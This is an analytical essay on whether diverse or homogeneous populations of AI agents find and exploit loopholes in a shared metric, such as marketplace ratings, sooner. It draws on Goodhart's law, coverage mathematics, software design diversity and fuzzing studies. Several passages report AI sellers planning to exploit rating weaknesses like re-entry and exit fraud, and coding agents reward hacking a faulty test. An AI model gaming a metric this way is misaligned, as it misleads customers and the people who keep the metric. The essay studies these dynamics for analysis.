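# Whether diverse or identical populations of AI agents break a shared metric faster

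## What does it mean for a population of agents to break a metric?

A metric is a proxy, a number that stands in for something people care about but find hard to measure. A school district uses test scores to judge teaching, and an online market uses customer ratings to judge sellers. Most proxies have loopholes, which are ways to raise the number without serving the goal behind it. When many AI agents earn rewards from one proxy, some are likely to find and exploit its loopholes. How soon that happens, and how much damage follows, may depend on how alike the agents are. A diverse population, whose members search by different methods, looks in more places and so might find a loophole sooner. A homogeneous population, such as a hundred copies of one AI model, might do more damage, because whatever one copy finds the others may find at about the same time. These two arguments conflict less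 than they seem to, because breaking a metric "faster" can mean several different things.

Suppose AI agents sell goods on an online platform. The platform's operators want satisfied customers, but they cannot observe satisfaction directly. So they ask customers to rate each sale, and they list sellers in order of average rating. Sellers near the top get most of the business. The operators are the keeper of this metric, the party that can inspect, repair or replace it.

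AI agents already have rating systems, such as ERC-8004, a public registry on several blockchains where clients rate the agents they say they have used. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains, though most were placeholders. On each chain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. For the median agent, one more top rating, typically costing between a quarter of a cent and six cents, was enough to lift the average above 90 out of 100.

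### Goodhart's law

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how several central banks in the early 1970s targeted monetary measures that had reliably tracked inflation. In most of these countries, the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described the pattern in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

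That sentence covers at least four mechanisms, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated and *Embedded Agency* (2019) also adopts. All four can occur in the market.

- Regressional: ratings contain noise, so the top-ranked seller is partly just lucky.
- Extremal: ratings track service well among ordinary sellers, but the very highest averages may belong to sellers who turn away every difficult customer.
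- Causal: good sellers tend to answer messages quickly, but a bad seller who starts answering quickly still ships bad goods.
- Adversarial: a seller works on the score itself, for example by buying fake reviews.

Loopholes belong mostly to the adversarial kind, although a seller can stumble on one without any plan to cheat.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and ask how well M correlates with G among the options that score highest on M. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions, this correlation fades very slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms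 the goal.

Loopholes seem likely to produce thick tails, because an exploit can move a score by an amount unrelated to service. The most-rated agent on ERC-8004 had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single crafted rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. For a keeper's purposes, the market's metric has broken once a high score no longer gives customers a reason to expect good service.

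Until recently, deliberate manipulation of a proxy by an AI system was mostly a forecast. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left the adversarial mechanism out of its results because the models it studied were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that its findings might fail once models were. People had to write the cheating strategies themselves, and Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, did so for simulated markets. They describe five weaknesses in the rating systems of the time:

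- Reputation lag: a seller cheats many customers in the days before the first bad ratings arrive.
- Value imbalance: a seller earns good ratings on small sales and then cheats on a large one, because every rating counts the same.
- Re-entry: a seller with a ruined score opens a new account.
- Initial window: a buyer who relies only on personal experience has none at first, and a seller can cheat that buyer before any accumulates.
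- Exit: a seller who is about to leave has no further use for a good score.

The programs cheated successfully without knowing which rating system was in use. The work also found two previously unreported tactics, both of which involve flooding the market with offers. Whoever maintains a metric should probably assume that the list of known loopholes is incomplete.

By 2026, people no longer had to write the strategies. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told AI sellers to maximize profit and let them know they could advertise any quality they liked. The sellers made plans to exploit all five weaknesses Kerr and Cohen described, without being told to attack the rating system.

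### Many agents, one scoring rule

Goodhart's law usually describes one optimizer and one target. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends it to several agents that each optimize a metric "without any explicit coordination". The market fits this description because each seller has its own score, one rule produces all the scores, and no seller needs to know what the others are doing.

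Three of Manheim's five failure modes matter here. In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system into a state that none of them could have reached or foreseen alone. In adversarial optimization, an agent studies how a victim makes decisions and picks out the cases the victim handles badly, as a seller might do with the platform's ranking. In input spoofing, an agent feeds false evidence into the victim's data. Manheim gives false reviews as one example.

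The remaining two, coordination failure and goal co-option, are less relevant to the question. Coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals waste resources competing with each other. In goal co-option, an agent takes control of the computer on which the victim runs, and the quality of the metric then hardly matters. Kerr and Cohen also exclude such takeovers, since their attacks consist only of sales that the market's rules permit.

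In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, each agent i raises its own metric by an amount x_i. The shared goal has the value a plus the sum of all the x_i if that sum is at or below a threshold T, and a minus the sum if it is above T. Suppose each of 100 sellers starts asking only its happiest customers for ratings, and each contributes 1 to the sum. With T = 30, the thirtieth seller brings the goal to a + 30 and the thirty-first drops it to a − 31. Each seller contributed little, and none could see the threshold coming. The result depends only on how many sellers do this, and would be the same if they had all found the trick in the same way or in thirty-one different ways.

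Manheim also says an uncoordinated agent will probably find it easier and more rewarding to manipulate factors that no other agent is manipulating yet. That gives agents a reason to spread out over different loopholes, if they can.

### Four meanings of "faster"

Suppose two populations of sellers start work on the same day under the same scoring rule. There are at least four ways to decide which broke the metric faster.

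1. Time to first discovery: how long it takes until any seller finds any loophole.
2. Time to wide coverage. Coverage is the share of all loopholes that at least one seller has found, and the clock stops when it reaches some high level, such as eight in ten.
3. Time until the exploiting sellers exceed the tolerance, meaning the share of agents that can exploit the proxy before it stops being useful.
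4. Total harm before repair: take the number of sellers exploiting a loophole each day, multiply by the harm each one does, and add up the days until the keeper fixes the metric. This is an amount and not a time, but it is probably what the keeper cares about most.

A population can come first on one of these measures and last on another. If one seller out of a hundred discovers re-entry in the first week and no other seller ever finds a loophole, first discovery is early, but the other ninety-nine scores still measure what they should and the ranking stays useful. If instead nobody finds anything for a year and then all hundred sellers discover value imbalance in the same week, first discovery is late and coverage is poor, but the ranking is worthless by the end of that week. Total harm could still be modest in the second case if the collapse is so obvious that the keeper steps in at once,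 and a handful of exploits that nobody notices for years might harm customers more.

Coverage matters most when the keeper repairs loopholes one at a time. A single patch restores the score if the sellers know of only one loophole, but if they know of eight, they can switch to another.

Tolerance depends heavily on how the keeper computes the score. Statisticians have a related idea, the breakdown point: the fraction of corrupt data that suffices to push a result anywhere at all. Xiong and colleagues point out that it is zero for a mean and about 50% for a median. (The breakdown point counts bad ratings and tolerance counts agents, so the two match only if each agent controls a similar number of ratings.)

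In a second case, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty for AI merchants that invent product features. The simulated platform never learns which claims are true and sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. To avoid punishing honest merchants, it estimates the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, and penalizes only complaints above that rate plus a margin. The estimate works as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. If liars become more common than nearly honest merchants, the platform can start to mistake the rate of complaints against liars for the normal rate, unless it adjusts its method. The share of liars the metric can withstand therefore depends on a statistical assumption that its keeper could easily overlook.

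### How agents can differ

"Diverse" is as ambiguous as "faster", because agents can differ in their search methods, luck, readiness to cheat and goals.

The argument for diversity is that two AI models with different training may look for weaknesses in different places, and each may have some loopholes it never finds, however often it tries.

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so two copies of one model with the same instructions can still try different things. Lei and colleagues studied a market with ten sellers in each run, all of them GPT-4o, an old model by now. When the researchers asked about their plans, every seller meant to exploit the exit weakness. Plans to exploit the other weaknesses were less common, with rates of 63% for re-entry, 43% for the initial window, 23% for value imbalance and 16% for reputation lag. These figures cover stated plans rather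 than actions, and each seller remembered its own trading history, so chance may not explain all of the variation. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports something similar in cooperative games, where agents were inconsistent in choosing between two workable strategies. Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy made them coordinate worse.

Still, copies can only drift apart so far. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of one model tend to settle on the same action and have no good way to split up when a game rewards them for acting differently. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that pairs of models that answer alike without incentives tend to keep doing so even when they have an incentive to diverge. Manheim's reason for agents to spread out may therefore have little effect on copies. A copy that misses a loophole through bad luck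 may find it on the next attempt, but more attempts won't help if it missed the loophole because of a blind spot.

An agent that finds a loophole may not be willing to use it. Willingness varies between models, and within one model it varies with the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The teammate's code also showed them how to cheat, so part of the increase could come from knowledge rather than willingness. But when Vaid kept the code in view and added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, and that drop has to come from willingness. Claude Opus 5.5, with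 an accepted cheat in view, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents that are otherwise identical can behave differently if their aims differ. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller who can use a good reputation to commit one large fraud, then start again under a new identity. Fraud pays when the immediate gain exceeds the future income from the old reputation plus the cost of starting over. A better reputation increases both the future income the seller would lose and the amount the seller could steal. Two sellers with the same skill and the same knowledge of the re-entry loophole can therefore make opposite choices if one cares less about future income.

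### Ten loopholes and 100 agents

A simplified version of the market isolates the first of these differences. The rating score has ten loopholes, and 100 sellers search for them. In each attempt, a type A seller has a 0.02 probability of finding each of loopholes 1 to 5 and no chance of finding 6 to 10. For type B sellers, these probabilities are reversed. The homogeneous population has 100 type A sellers, and the diverse one has 50 of each type.

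Both types are equally good at searching, so any gap between the two populations comes from the mix of types. All the sellers want a high score and are equally willing to exploit any loophole they find. They do not share discoveries. The only source of chance is the 0.02 probability, so on a given attempt one type A seller may find loophole 3 while another finds nothing.

The example is unrealistic in some ways. Real blind spots are rarely total, and real agents do copy each other, as Vaid's did. The example also treats all attempts as independent, which is doubtful in a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models and may succeed and fail together. The tolerance and the search cost are not yet specified. The tolerance depends on the scoring rule, and the search cost of each additional attempt affects how many attempts each seller makes.

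## Why would diverse searchers find more loopholes?

Suppose each of the 100 sellers in the example makes one independent attempt. A type A seller misses loophole 1 with probability 0.98, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The same holds for loopholes 2 to 5, and no type A seller can find loopholes 6 to 10. On average, the homogeneous population finds 5 × 0.867 ≈ 4.3 of the ten loopholes.

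In the even mix, only 50 sellers can find loophole 1, and the probability that they all miss it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The other 50 have the same odds on each of loopholes 6 to 10, so the mix finds 10 × 0.636 ≈ 6.4 loopholes on average. Replacing half of the type A sellers with type B sellers lowers the expected number of finds among loopholes 1 to 5 only from 4.3 to 3.2, because many of the removed sellers would have found only what others found anyway. The type B sellers add, on average, 3.2 loopholes that type A never finds.

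### A mix beats the average type

The same argument works for any number of types and any probabilities. Let q_ij be the probability that one attempt by an agent of type j finds loophole i. If attempts are independent, a homogeneous population of N agents of type j misses loophole i with probability

m_ij = (1 − q_ij)^N.

A population split evenly among K types, with N/K agents each, misses loophole i only if every agent misses it. The probability of this is the product of (1 − q_ij)^(N/K) over all the types. This product equals the K-th root of m_i1 × m_i2 × … × m_iK, which is the geometric mean of the miss probabilities of the K homogeneous populations.

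A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. For loophole 1 in the example, the miss probabilities are 13% for a population of type A and 100% for one of type B. Their arithmetic mean is 57% and their geometric mean is 36%. Summing over all the loopholes shows that an even mix finds at least as many, in expectation, as the homogeneous populations do on average. It finds more in expectation unless all types are equally good at finding each loophole.

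This result compares the mix with the average of the homogeneous populations, so it is most useful to someone who doesn't know which type searches best. A mix can still find fewer loopholes than the best single type. Suppose the market has type C instead of type B. Type C also finds only loopholes 6 to 10, but with a probability of 0.002 per attempt instead of 0.02. A hundred type C sellers find 0.9 loopholes on average, and an even mix of A and C finds 3.7. That is more than the average of the two homogeneous populations (2.6) but less than the 4.3 that type A finds alone. For the even mix to beat type A alone, type C's probability per attempt would have to be at least about a quarter of type A's.

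Replacing even one type A seller with a type C seller would lower the expected number of loopholes found here. The hundredth type A seller adds 0.0135 to that number, since most of what that seller finds is already known, while the first type C seller adds only 0.01. But the last type A seller adds less as the population grows, and at 115 sellers that contribution falls below 0.01. From then on, replacing a type A seller with a type C seller raises the expected number. Weak but different members are therefore more useful in large populations than in small ones, and they also become more useful when the same sellers make repeated attempts.

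### First discovery is a different matter

A single attempt by a seller of either type has a 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6% chance of finding at least one loophole. In both populations, the first success therefore comes after about ten attempts on average if the sellers take turns, and the chance that nobody finds anything is about 1 in 24,000 if all 100 search at once. So the mixed population doesn't find its first loophole any sooner, even though it covers far more loopholes.

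For a given set of loopholes and independent attempts, the probability that no agent finds a loophole is the product of each agent's probability of finding none. This probability doesn't depend on whether two agents would find the same loophole or different ones. If one type of agent is more likely than the others to find a loophole on a given attempt, a population made up entirely of that type will find its first loophole soonest.

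Two changes to the example restore the advantage of diversity. One is to assume that all copies of a type act identically, rather than independently. Then 100 type A sellers amount to one attempt, with a 9.6% chance of finding anything. Fifty type A sellers and 50 type B sellers amount to two attempts, with a chance of 1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%. A second type nearly doubles the chance, but both figures are far below the near-certainty that 100 independent attempts give. For first discovery, whether copies act independently seems to matter much more than whether there are one or two types.

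The other change is to assume that the rating score has only one loophole, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. First discovery and complete coverage are then the same event. The homogeneous population finds the loophole with probability 43% and the mix with probability 64%, which are the earlier averages divided by ten. Type A sellers still search independently, but one seller's failure is now evidence that the loophole is of a kind type A cannot find, and that the other 99 will probably fail too.

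### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. For some safety-critical systems, several teams write the same program separately, so that one version can make up for another's mistakes. Airbus used this approach in the A320. Early advocates of the approach hoped that the separately written versions would fail independently, so that two programs that each fail once in a thousand times would fail together once in a million.

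Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow even if the teams have no influence on each other at all. They define θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that come up in use gives

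P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The variance can be much larger than the other term. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through a made-up case with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0034% of the time. In this case they fail together 0.37% of the time, which is over a hundred times higher.

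The review also describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This reduced the benefit of combining versions, but groups of three that decided by majority were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

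Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages. Method A then has its own difficulty function θ_A, and method B has θ_B. The probability that a program of each kind fails on the same input becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

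A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

The model applies to the sellers if we treat a loophole as an input and a miss as a failure. Suppose we split the population into two batches of 50. One type A batch misses 68% of the ten loopholes on average. If a second batch missed loopholes independently of the first, the two together would miss 0.68², or about 47%. When the second batch is also type A, they miss 57%, because the loopholes the first batch missed are mostly ones type A cannot find. When the second batch is type B, they miss 36%. The gap between 57% and 47% is Eckhardt and Lee's variance, and the gap between 47% and 36% is Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance.

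Finding faults in a program is even closer to finding loopholes in a metric. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the model to this task in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They used data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code to find faults, and 36 tested how the program behaved. The researchers used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate what pairs of students would miss on average.

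| Share of faults missed | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

In program 2, the two methods had nearly opposite weaknesses: 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of checkers missed another. In program 1, the faults that were hard for checkers were, if anything, slightly harder for testers too, and a mixed pair still did best. So diversity can help even when the methods' weaknesses overlap somewhat. However, the numbers of students and faults were small, and nobody observed actual pairs at work.

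If several methods are equally good, including in combination, it is best to divide a fixed amount of effort evenly among them. With five attempts and three methods, for example, AABBC beats AAABC. Littlewood and colleagues limit this result to equally good methods. When one method is better than another, the best split depends on how much better it is and how much their weaknesses overlap, as with types A and C above.

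The result also applies only where one success is enough. Coverage meets this condition because a population misses a loophole only if every member misses it. The result does not extend to systems that need a majority of versions to be right. Littlewood and colleagues note that, when three versions decide by majority, a diverse set of equally reliable methods can do worse than a single method. Reaching a metric's tolerance also depends on how many agents succeed, so the case for diversity in finding loopholes gives little guidance on how quickly a population gets there.

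### Can diversity beat ability?

Pairs of weaker methods sometimes beat pairs of stronger ones. In the software model, methods A and B can each be more reliable than C or D, yet a C program paired with a D program can fail less often than either A with A or A with B, if the weaknesses of C and D differ enough. Hong and Page (2004) made a much broader claim of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They used a theorem and a simulation to argue that a randomly selected team can outperform a team of the best individuals, and their claim has since influenced debates about hiring, university admissions and democracy.

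In the theorem, agents look for the single best solution in a finite set. Each agent is a fixed rule that takes a starting solution and returns one that is at least as good. The agents work in relay, each starting where the previous one stopped. Hong and Page assume that:

- every agent, from some starting points, gets stuck before reaching the best solution;
- wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent can improve on it;
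- one agent is better on average than all the others.

They also assume that applying the same rule twice gives the same result as applying it once, so a second copy of an agent contributes nothing. They conclude that if one draws enough agents at random, with repeats, there is a group size at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticizes nearly every part of this theorem. She explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six kinds of agent. Fifty throws almost certainly include all six kinds, which by assumption always reach the best solution together. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best 50 agents, you almost certainly get 50 copies of the single best kind, and they get stuck wherever one copy would. The random group wins only because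 it contains every kind of agent, including the best one, while the other group contains only one kind. Thompson calls the theorem trivial for this reason. She also found that it is false as originally stated, because an agent might move between two solutions of equal value without making any progress.

The simulation does not depend on the theorem. It places random values on a circle of 2,000 points, and each agent searches for high values by trying three fixed step lengths in turn. Thompson reproduced the finding that ten random agents beat the ten best, but disputed that diversity was the reason. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. In her view, the simulation illustrated the benefits of randomness, a familiar idea in computer science.

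The theorem's defenders answered some of these criticisms. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report that Page fixed the problem of ties in 2015 and that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, contrary to one of Thompson's main claims. In their own replication, with groups of nine and values from 1 to 100, the random group averaged 94.82 and the group of top performers 92.53. The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But they treat the simulation as the main support for the claim, which leaves Thompson's charge that the theorem is trivial largely unanswered.

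Grim and colleagues' more important finding is that the top performers in the simulation are merely lucky. The values are completely random, so step lengths that work well on one circle are no more likely than others to work well on the next. When they made neighboring points similar in value, success on one problem predicted success on others, and groups of top performers typically won. The outcome also depended on how the group worked together and how many search methods were available.

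Other critics are harsher. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions for what it considers a fair comparison and derives a theorem called "Ability trumps diversity". *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes, after another replication, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

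The theorem's clone assumption matters most for loopholes. Thompson objects that ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall, whereas ten copies of an algorithm would. This is a good reason not to apply the theorem to hiring, but it is a much weaker objection when the searchers are copies of one AI model, since they might come close to duplicating one another. The theorem's homogeneous group is the population of identical type A sellers above, whose 100 attempts are worth no more than one.

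However, skill at finding loopholes probably carries over between metrics. Kerr and Cohen's programs cheated successfully without knowing which rating system they faced, so finding loopholes seems closer to the smoother problems where ability helped. If so, a population of only the most capable model could find more loopholes than a mix that includes much weaker models, as type A did against the mix with type C.

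*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* separates two reasons why random groups can beat groups of top performers: diverse groups explore in more directions, and top performers tend to resemble each other. The coverage calculation includes only the wider exploration. But the resemblance among top performers could affect which populations exist. If every seller on a platform picks the agent with the best track record, the sellers may unintentionally end up with very similar agents.

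### How much do identical searchers lose?

The example has two extremes, copies that search independently and copies that all do the same thing. Between them are identical searchers that cannot communicate but use a method designed to avoid duplication. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, worked out exactly the best that such searchers can do on a simple search problem.

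A treasure lies in one of an infinite list of numbered boxes, and each searcher can open one box per step. Finding the treasure is more urgent if it is in a low-numbered box. A lone searcher does best to open the boxes in order, reaching box x at step x. If k searchers can coordinate, they divide up the boxes and reach the treasure k times as fast. If they cannot communicate and all open the boxes in order, they open the same box at every step and are no faster than one searcher.

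Randomizing recovers much of the loss. In the method that Fraigniaud and colleagues propose, each searcher spends its first two steps on boxes chosen at random from the first k + 1, the next two on boxes from the first 2(k + 1), and so on, without opening any box twice. All the searchers run this same method with their own random choices. For treasures far down the list, they find the treasure faster than a lone searcher by a factor of

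(k/4) × (1 + 1/k)².

This speedup is 9/8 for two searchers, 4/3 for three and about 25 for 100. No method without communication can do better. So identical searchers are at most four times slower than perfectly coordinated ones, however many there are.

The calculation resembles the one for loopholes. If N(x,t) is the probability that one searcher has not opened box x by time t, then the probability that k independent copies have all failed to open it is N(x,t)^k. When every copy opens boxes in the same order, N(x,t) is either 1 or 0, so raising it to the power k changes nothing and extra copies don't help. With a little randomness in each searcher, a large group can do much better than one searcher. If each of 100 copies has only a 10% chance of having opened the box, the probability that all of them have missed it is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

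The loss is smaller if the searchers know more about where the treasure is likely to be. *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018) considers the case where it is equally likely to be in any of M boxes. The best method without communication is then for each searcher to keep opening boxes at random from those it hasn't tried. On average, k searchers need about M/(k + 1) steps, compared with M/(2k) with coordination, so they take nearly twice as long. If low-numbered boxes are more likely to hold the treasure, with the probability for box x proportional to 1/x^b for some b between 0 and 1, the factor is about 2 + b for large groups. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018) also places the treasure at random, but again measures the speed-up relative to a lone searcher opening boxes in order. The best possible speed-up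 is then close to k/3.

Giving up coordination also has a practical advantage. If one member of a coordinated team stops working, nobody opens the boxes assigned to it, whereas a group of identical random searchers that loses a member only becomes a little slower.

If this applied directly to loopholes, a homogeneous population would be at most a few times slower than a perfectly organized one, and the case for diversity would be modest. It may not, partly because the searchers have to randomize well, which means departing from what would be best for each of them alone. With 100 searchers, each opens its first box at random from the first 101, although a lone searcher would start with box 1. Sellers who each try the most promising trick first will all try the same one, and copies of AI models often randomize poorly.

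The other reason is that every searcher in these models can open every box. Randomizing reduces duplication, but it doesn't help searchers find loopholes that are outside their reach. A hundred type A sellers could divide loopholes 1 to 5 perfectly among themselves and still never find loophole 6, while a single type B seller has a 2% chance of finding it on the first attempt.

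## Does bug hunting bear out the case for diversity?

The coverage argument is hard to test on real metrics because hardly anyone knows how many loopholes a metric has. Software bugs are the best-measured substitute. A bug, like a loophole, is something a system allows but its makers never intended, and people find bugs by trying things in a space too large to check completely. Researchers can also run controlled comparisons by giving different searchers the same program and the same amount of time, repeating the search ten times, and counting what each one finds.

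Bug hunting is only partly like gaming a metric. Finding a flaw in a program, unlike finding one in a score, doesn't raise anybody's rating. Testing tools usually detect a bug because the program crashes, while an agent that stumbles on a loophole may notice only that its score went up. People who find bugs may also report them, often for a reward, and the developers can then fix them. But a seller who discovers that every rating counts the same, however small the sale, has good reason to keep quiet. Bug hunting is therefore good evidence about who finds which flaws, but weak evidence about how long a loophole stays open or how much harm it does.

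### Mixed teams of testing tools

A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzers generate these inputs in different ways. AFL alters inputs that worked before and keeps the altered versions that reach new parts of the code, while Radamsa makes variations on sample files without using any information about the program.

*EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compared six fuzzers with a mix of four: AFL, a modified AFL called AFLFast, libFuzzer and Radamsa. It averaged ten 24-hour runs on 24 widely used programs from a Google test suite. Each single fuzzer had four processor cores, as did the mix. A single fuzzer usually ran four copies of itself, while the mix ran each of its members on one core. The mix found 60 bugs, 67% more than the best single fuzzer and 140% more than the worst. On 15 other pieces of software, the mix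 found another 60 bugs, all previously unknown, while no single fuzzer found more than 35.

The results for individual programs suggest why. In openthread, libFuzzer found four bugs and the other five fuzzers found none. In one version of OpenSSL, AFL found five and libFuzzer found one. A tester who picked the best fuzzer for each program could have found 53 bugs, close to the mix's 60, so most of the mix's lead comes from not needing to know in advance which fuzzer suits which program. This matches the earlier result that a mix is most useful to someone who doesn't know which type searches best.

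Mixing adds very little when one tool is far better than the rest. Chen and colleagues also tested four small programs with planted bugs. Random changes to an input rarely satisfy the conditions needed to reach most of these bugs. QSYM, a fuzzer that works out which input would satisfy a condition, found 1,170 of the bugs. AFL and its two modified versions each found 14 at most. A mix of all four tools found 1,178.

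### How much of the gain came from sharing?

The fuzzers in the mix also helped each other. Every two minutes, a monitoring program gave all of them any input that had reached new code or caused a new crash. Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a bug behind two checks, where one fuzzer can get past only the first check and another only the second. If the first fuzzer shares an input that passes the first check, the other can build on it and reach the bug.

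The sellers in the earlier example don't share discoveries, so it matters how much of the gain depends on sharing. Chen and colleagues ran several combinations of fuzzers on the Google programs, always with four cores. FairFuzz, like AFLFast, is a modified version of AFL.

| Fuzzers | Shared inputs? | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| AFL (two copies), AFLFast, FairFuzz | No | 12 |
| AFL (two copies), AFLFast, FairFuzz | Yes | 37 |
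| AFL (four copies) | Yes | 34 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, QSYM | Yes | 41 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, libFuzzer | Yes | 53 |
| AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer, Radamsa | Yes | 60 |

The three close relatives found three times as many bugs when they shared inputs. Four copies of AFL that shared inputs found almost as many bugs as the relatives did with sharing, and far more than they did without it. But sharing doesn't explain the mix's lead over the single fuzzers, because the copies shared inputs too. Among the groups that shared, the total number of bugs found rose from 34 to 60 as the members became less alike.

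The results don't include the most diverse mix without sharing. That combination would most closely match rival sellers who search by different methods and keep their discoveries to themselves, so we can't tell how much of the advantage would remain among competitors. Some of it probably would, since libFuzzer's success on openthread doesn't seem to have depended on the other fuzzers, but a loophole that takes two different skills to reach might stay hidden.

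### Later tests

Several groups have since built their own mixes. Güler, Görz and colleagues (2020) built Cupid, a system that calculates which fuzzers to combine. It first estimates how likely each of eight fuzzers is to reach each branch, meaning each alternative path at a decision point in a program's code. These estimates are the q_ij of the previous section, with branches in place of loopholes. Cupid then selects the combination that should reach the most branches. On Google's test suite, its choice reached more branches than the mixes Chen and colleagues had picked by hand.

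That choice of fuzzers did not work as well on other programs. In *autofz*, Fu, Lee and Kim (2023) gave several mixes the same total processor time. On the Google programs, Cupid's four fuzzers did about as well as a six-fuzzer version of autofz, which keeps measuring each fuzzer's progress and shifts time to those doing best. On a different set of programs, autofz scored 84% higher on a measure of code reached. Fu and colleagues suspect that Cupid's training programs, which came from the Google suite, were too narrow. Two searchers that complement each other on one target may overlap on the next, and the same could be true of two AI models facing a new metric.

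Fu and colleagues also found that the best searcher can change during a single search. On one program, a fuzzer called Angora led at first, but two others overtook it after about two hours. Such reversals were more common when the fuzzers shared inputs. Overall, autofz found 152% more bugs on average than individual fuzzers did. Adding fuzzers to the group usually helped, but on a program called libarchive, a group of five reached less code when the researchers added AFL, one of the weakest fuzzers on that program. Autofz gave AFL only 2% of the time set aside for the most promising fuzzers, but it also had to keep checking whether AFL had become useful. This brought AFL's share of all the time to 8%, so a weak member can take time from the others even when the group mostly ignores it.

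The most sobering result comes from *BandFuzz* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which a mix of ten fuzzers ran on one processor core, the same as each single fuzzer. The score for each program was the number of branches reached, as a percentage of the most any fuzzer reached there. Averaged over 21 programs, the mix scored 95.26 and the best single fuzzer, AFL++, scored 94.46. That difference is below 1%, which counts as chance under the benchmark's rules. AFL++ was so much better than the other fuzzers that it got most of the mix's running time, and on one program, openthread, the mix did clearly worse than AFL++ alone (77 against 90).

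Branch counts may understate the benefit, though. The mix in *EnFuzz* reached only 13% to 26% more branches than the single fuzzers, yet found 67% to 140% more bugs. In a 2024 competition that counted artificial faults instead of branches, BandFuzz scored 98 and the runner-up 86, but the published results don't include AFL++. A later system, described in *RCFuzz Recommendation based Collaborative Fuzzer*, also outperformed individual fuzzers at reaching code and finding crashes in tests on 47 programs.

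In Shi and colleagues' tests, which used four programs, the mix reached 9.6% more branches with sharing than without it. Choosing fuzzers at random, instead of learning which ones were productive, reduced the number of branches reached by 22%. Independent sellers have nobody to direct their effort in this way, so the results for well-managed mixes probably overstate what an unmanaged diverse population would achieve.

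### People hunting for rewards

Bug bounty programs come closer to an unmanaged population. A company invites outside researchers to look for security bugs and pays for each valid report. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 such programs on the platform HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs.

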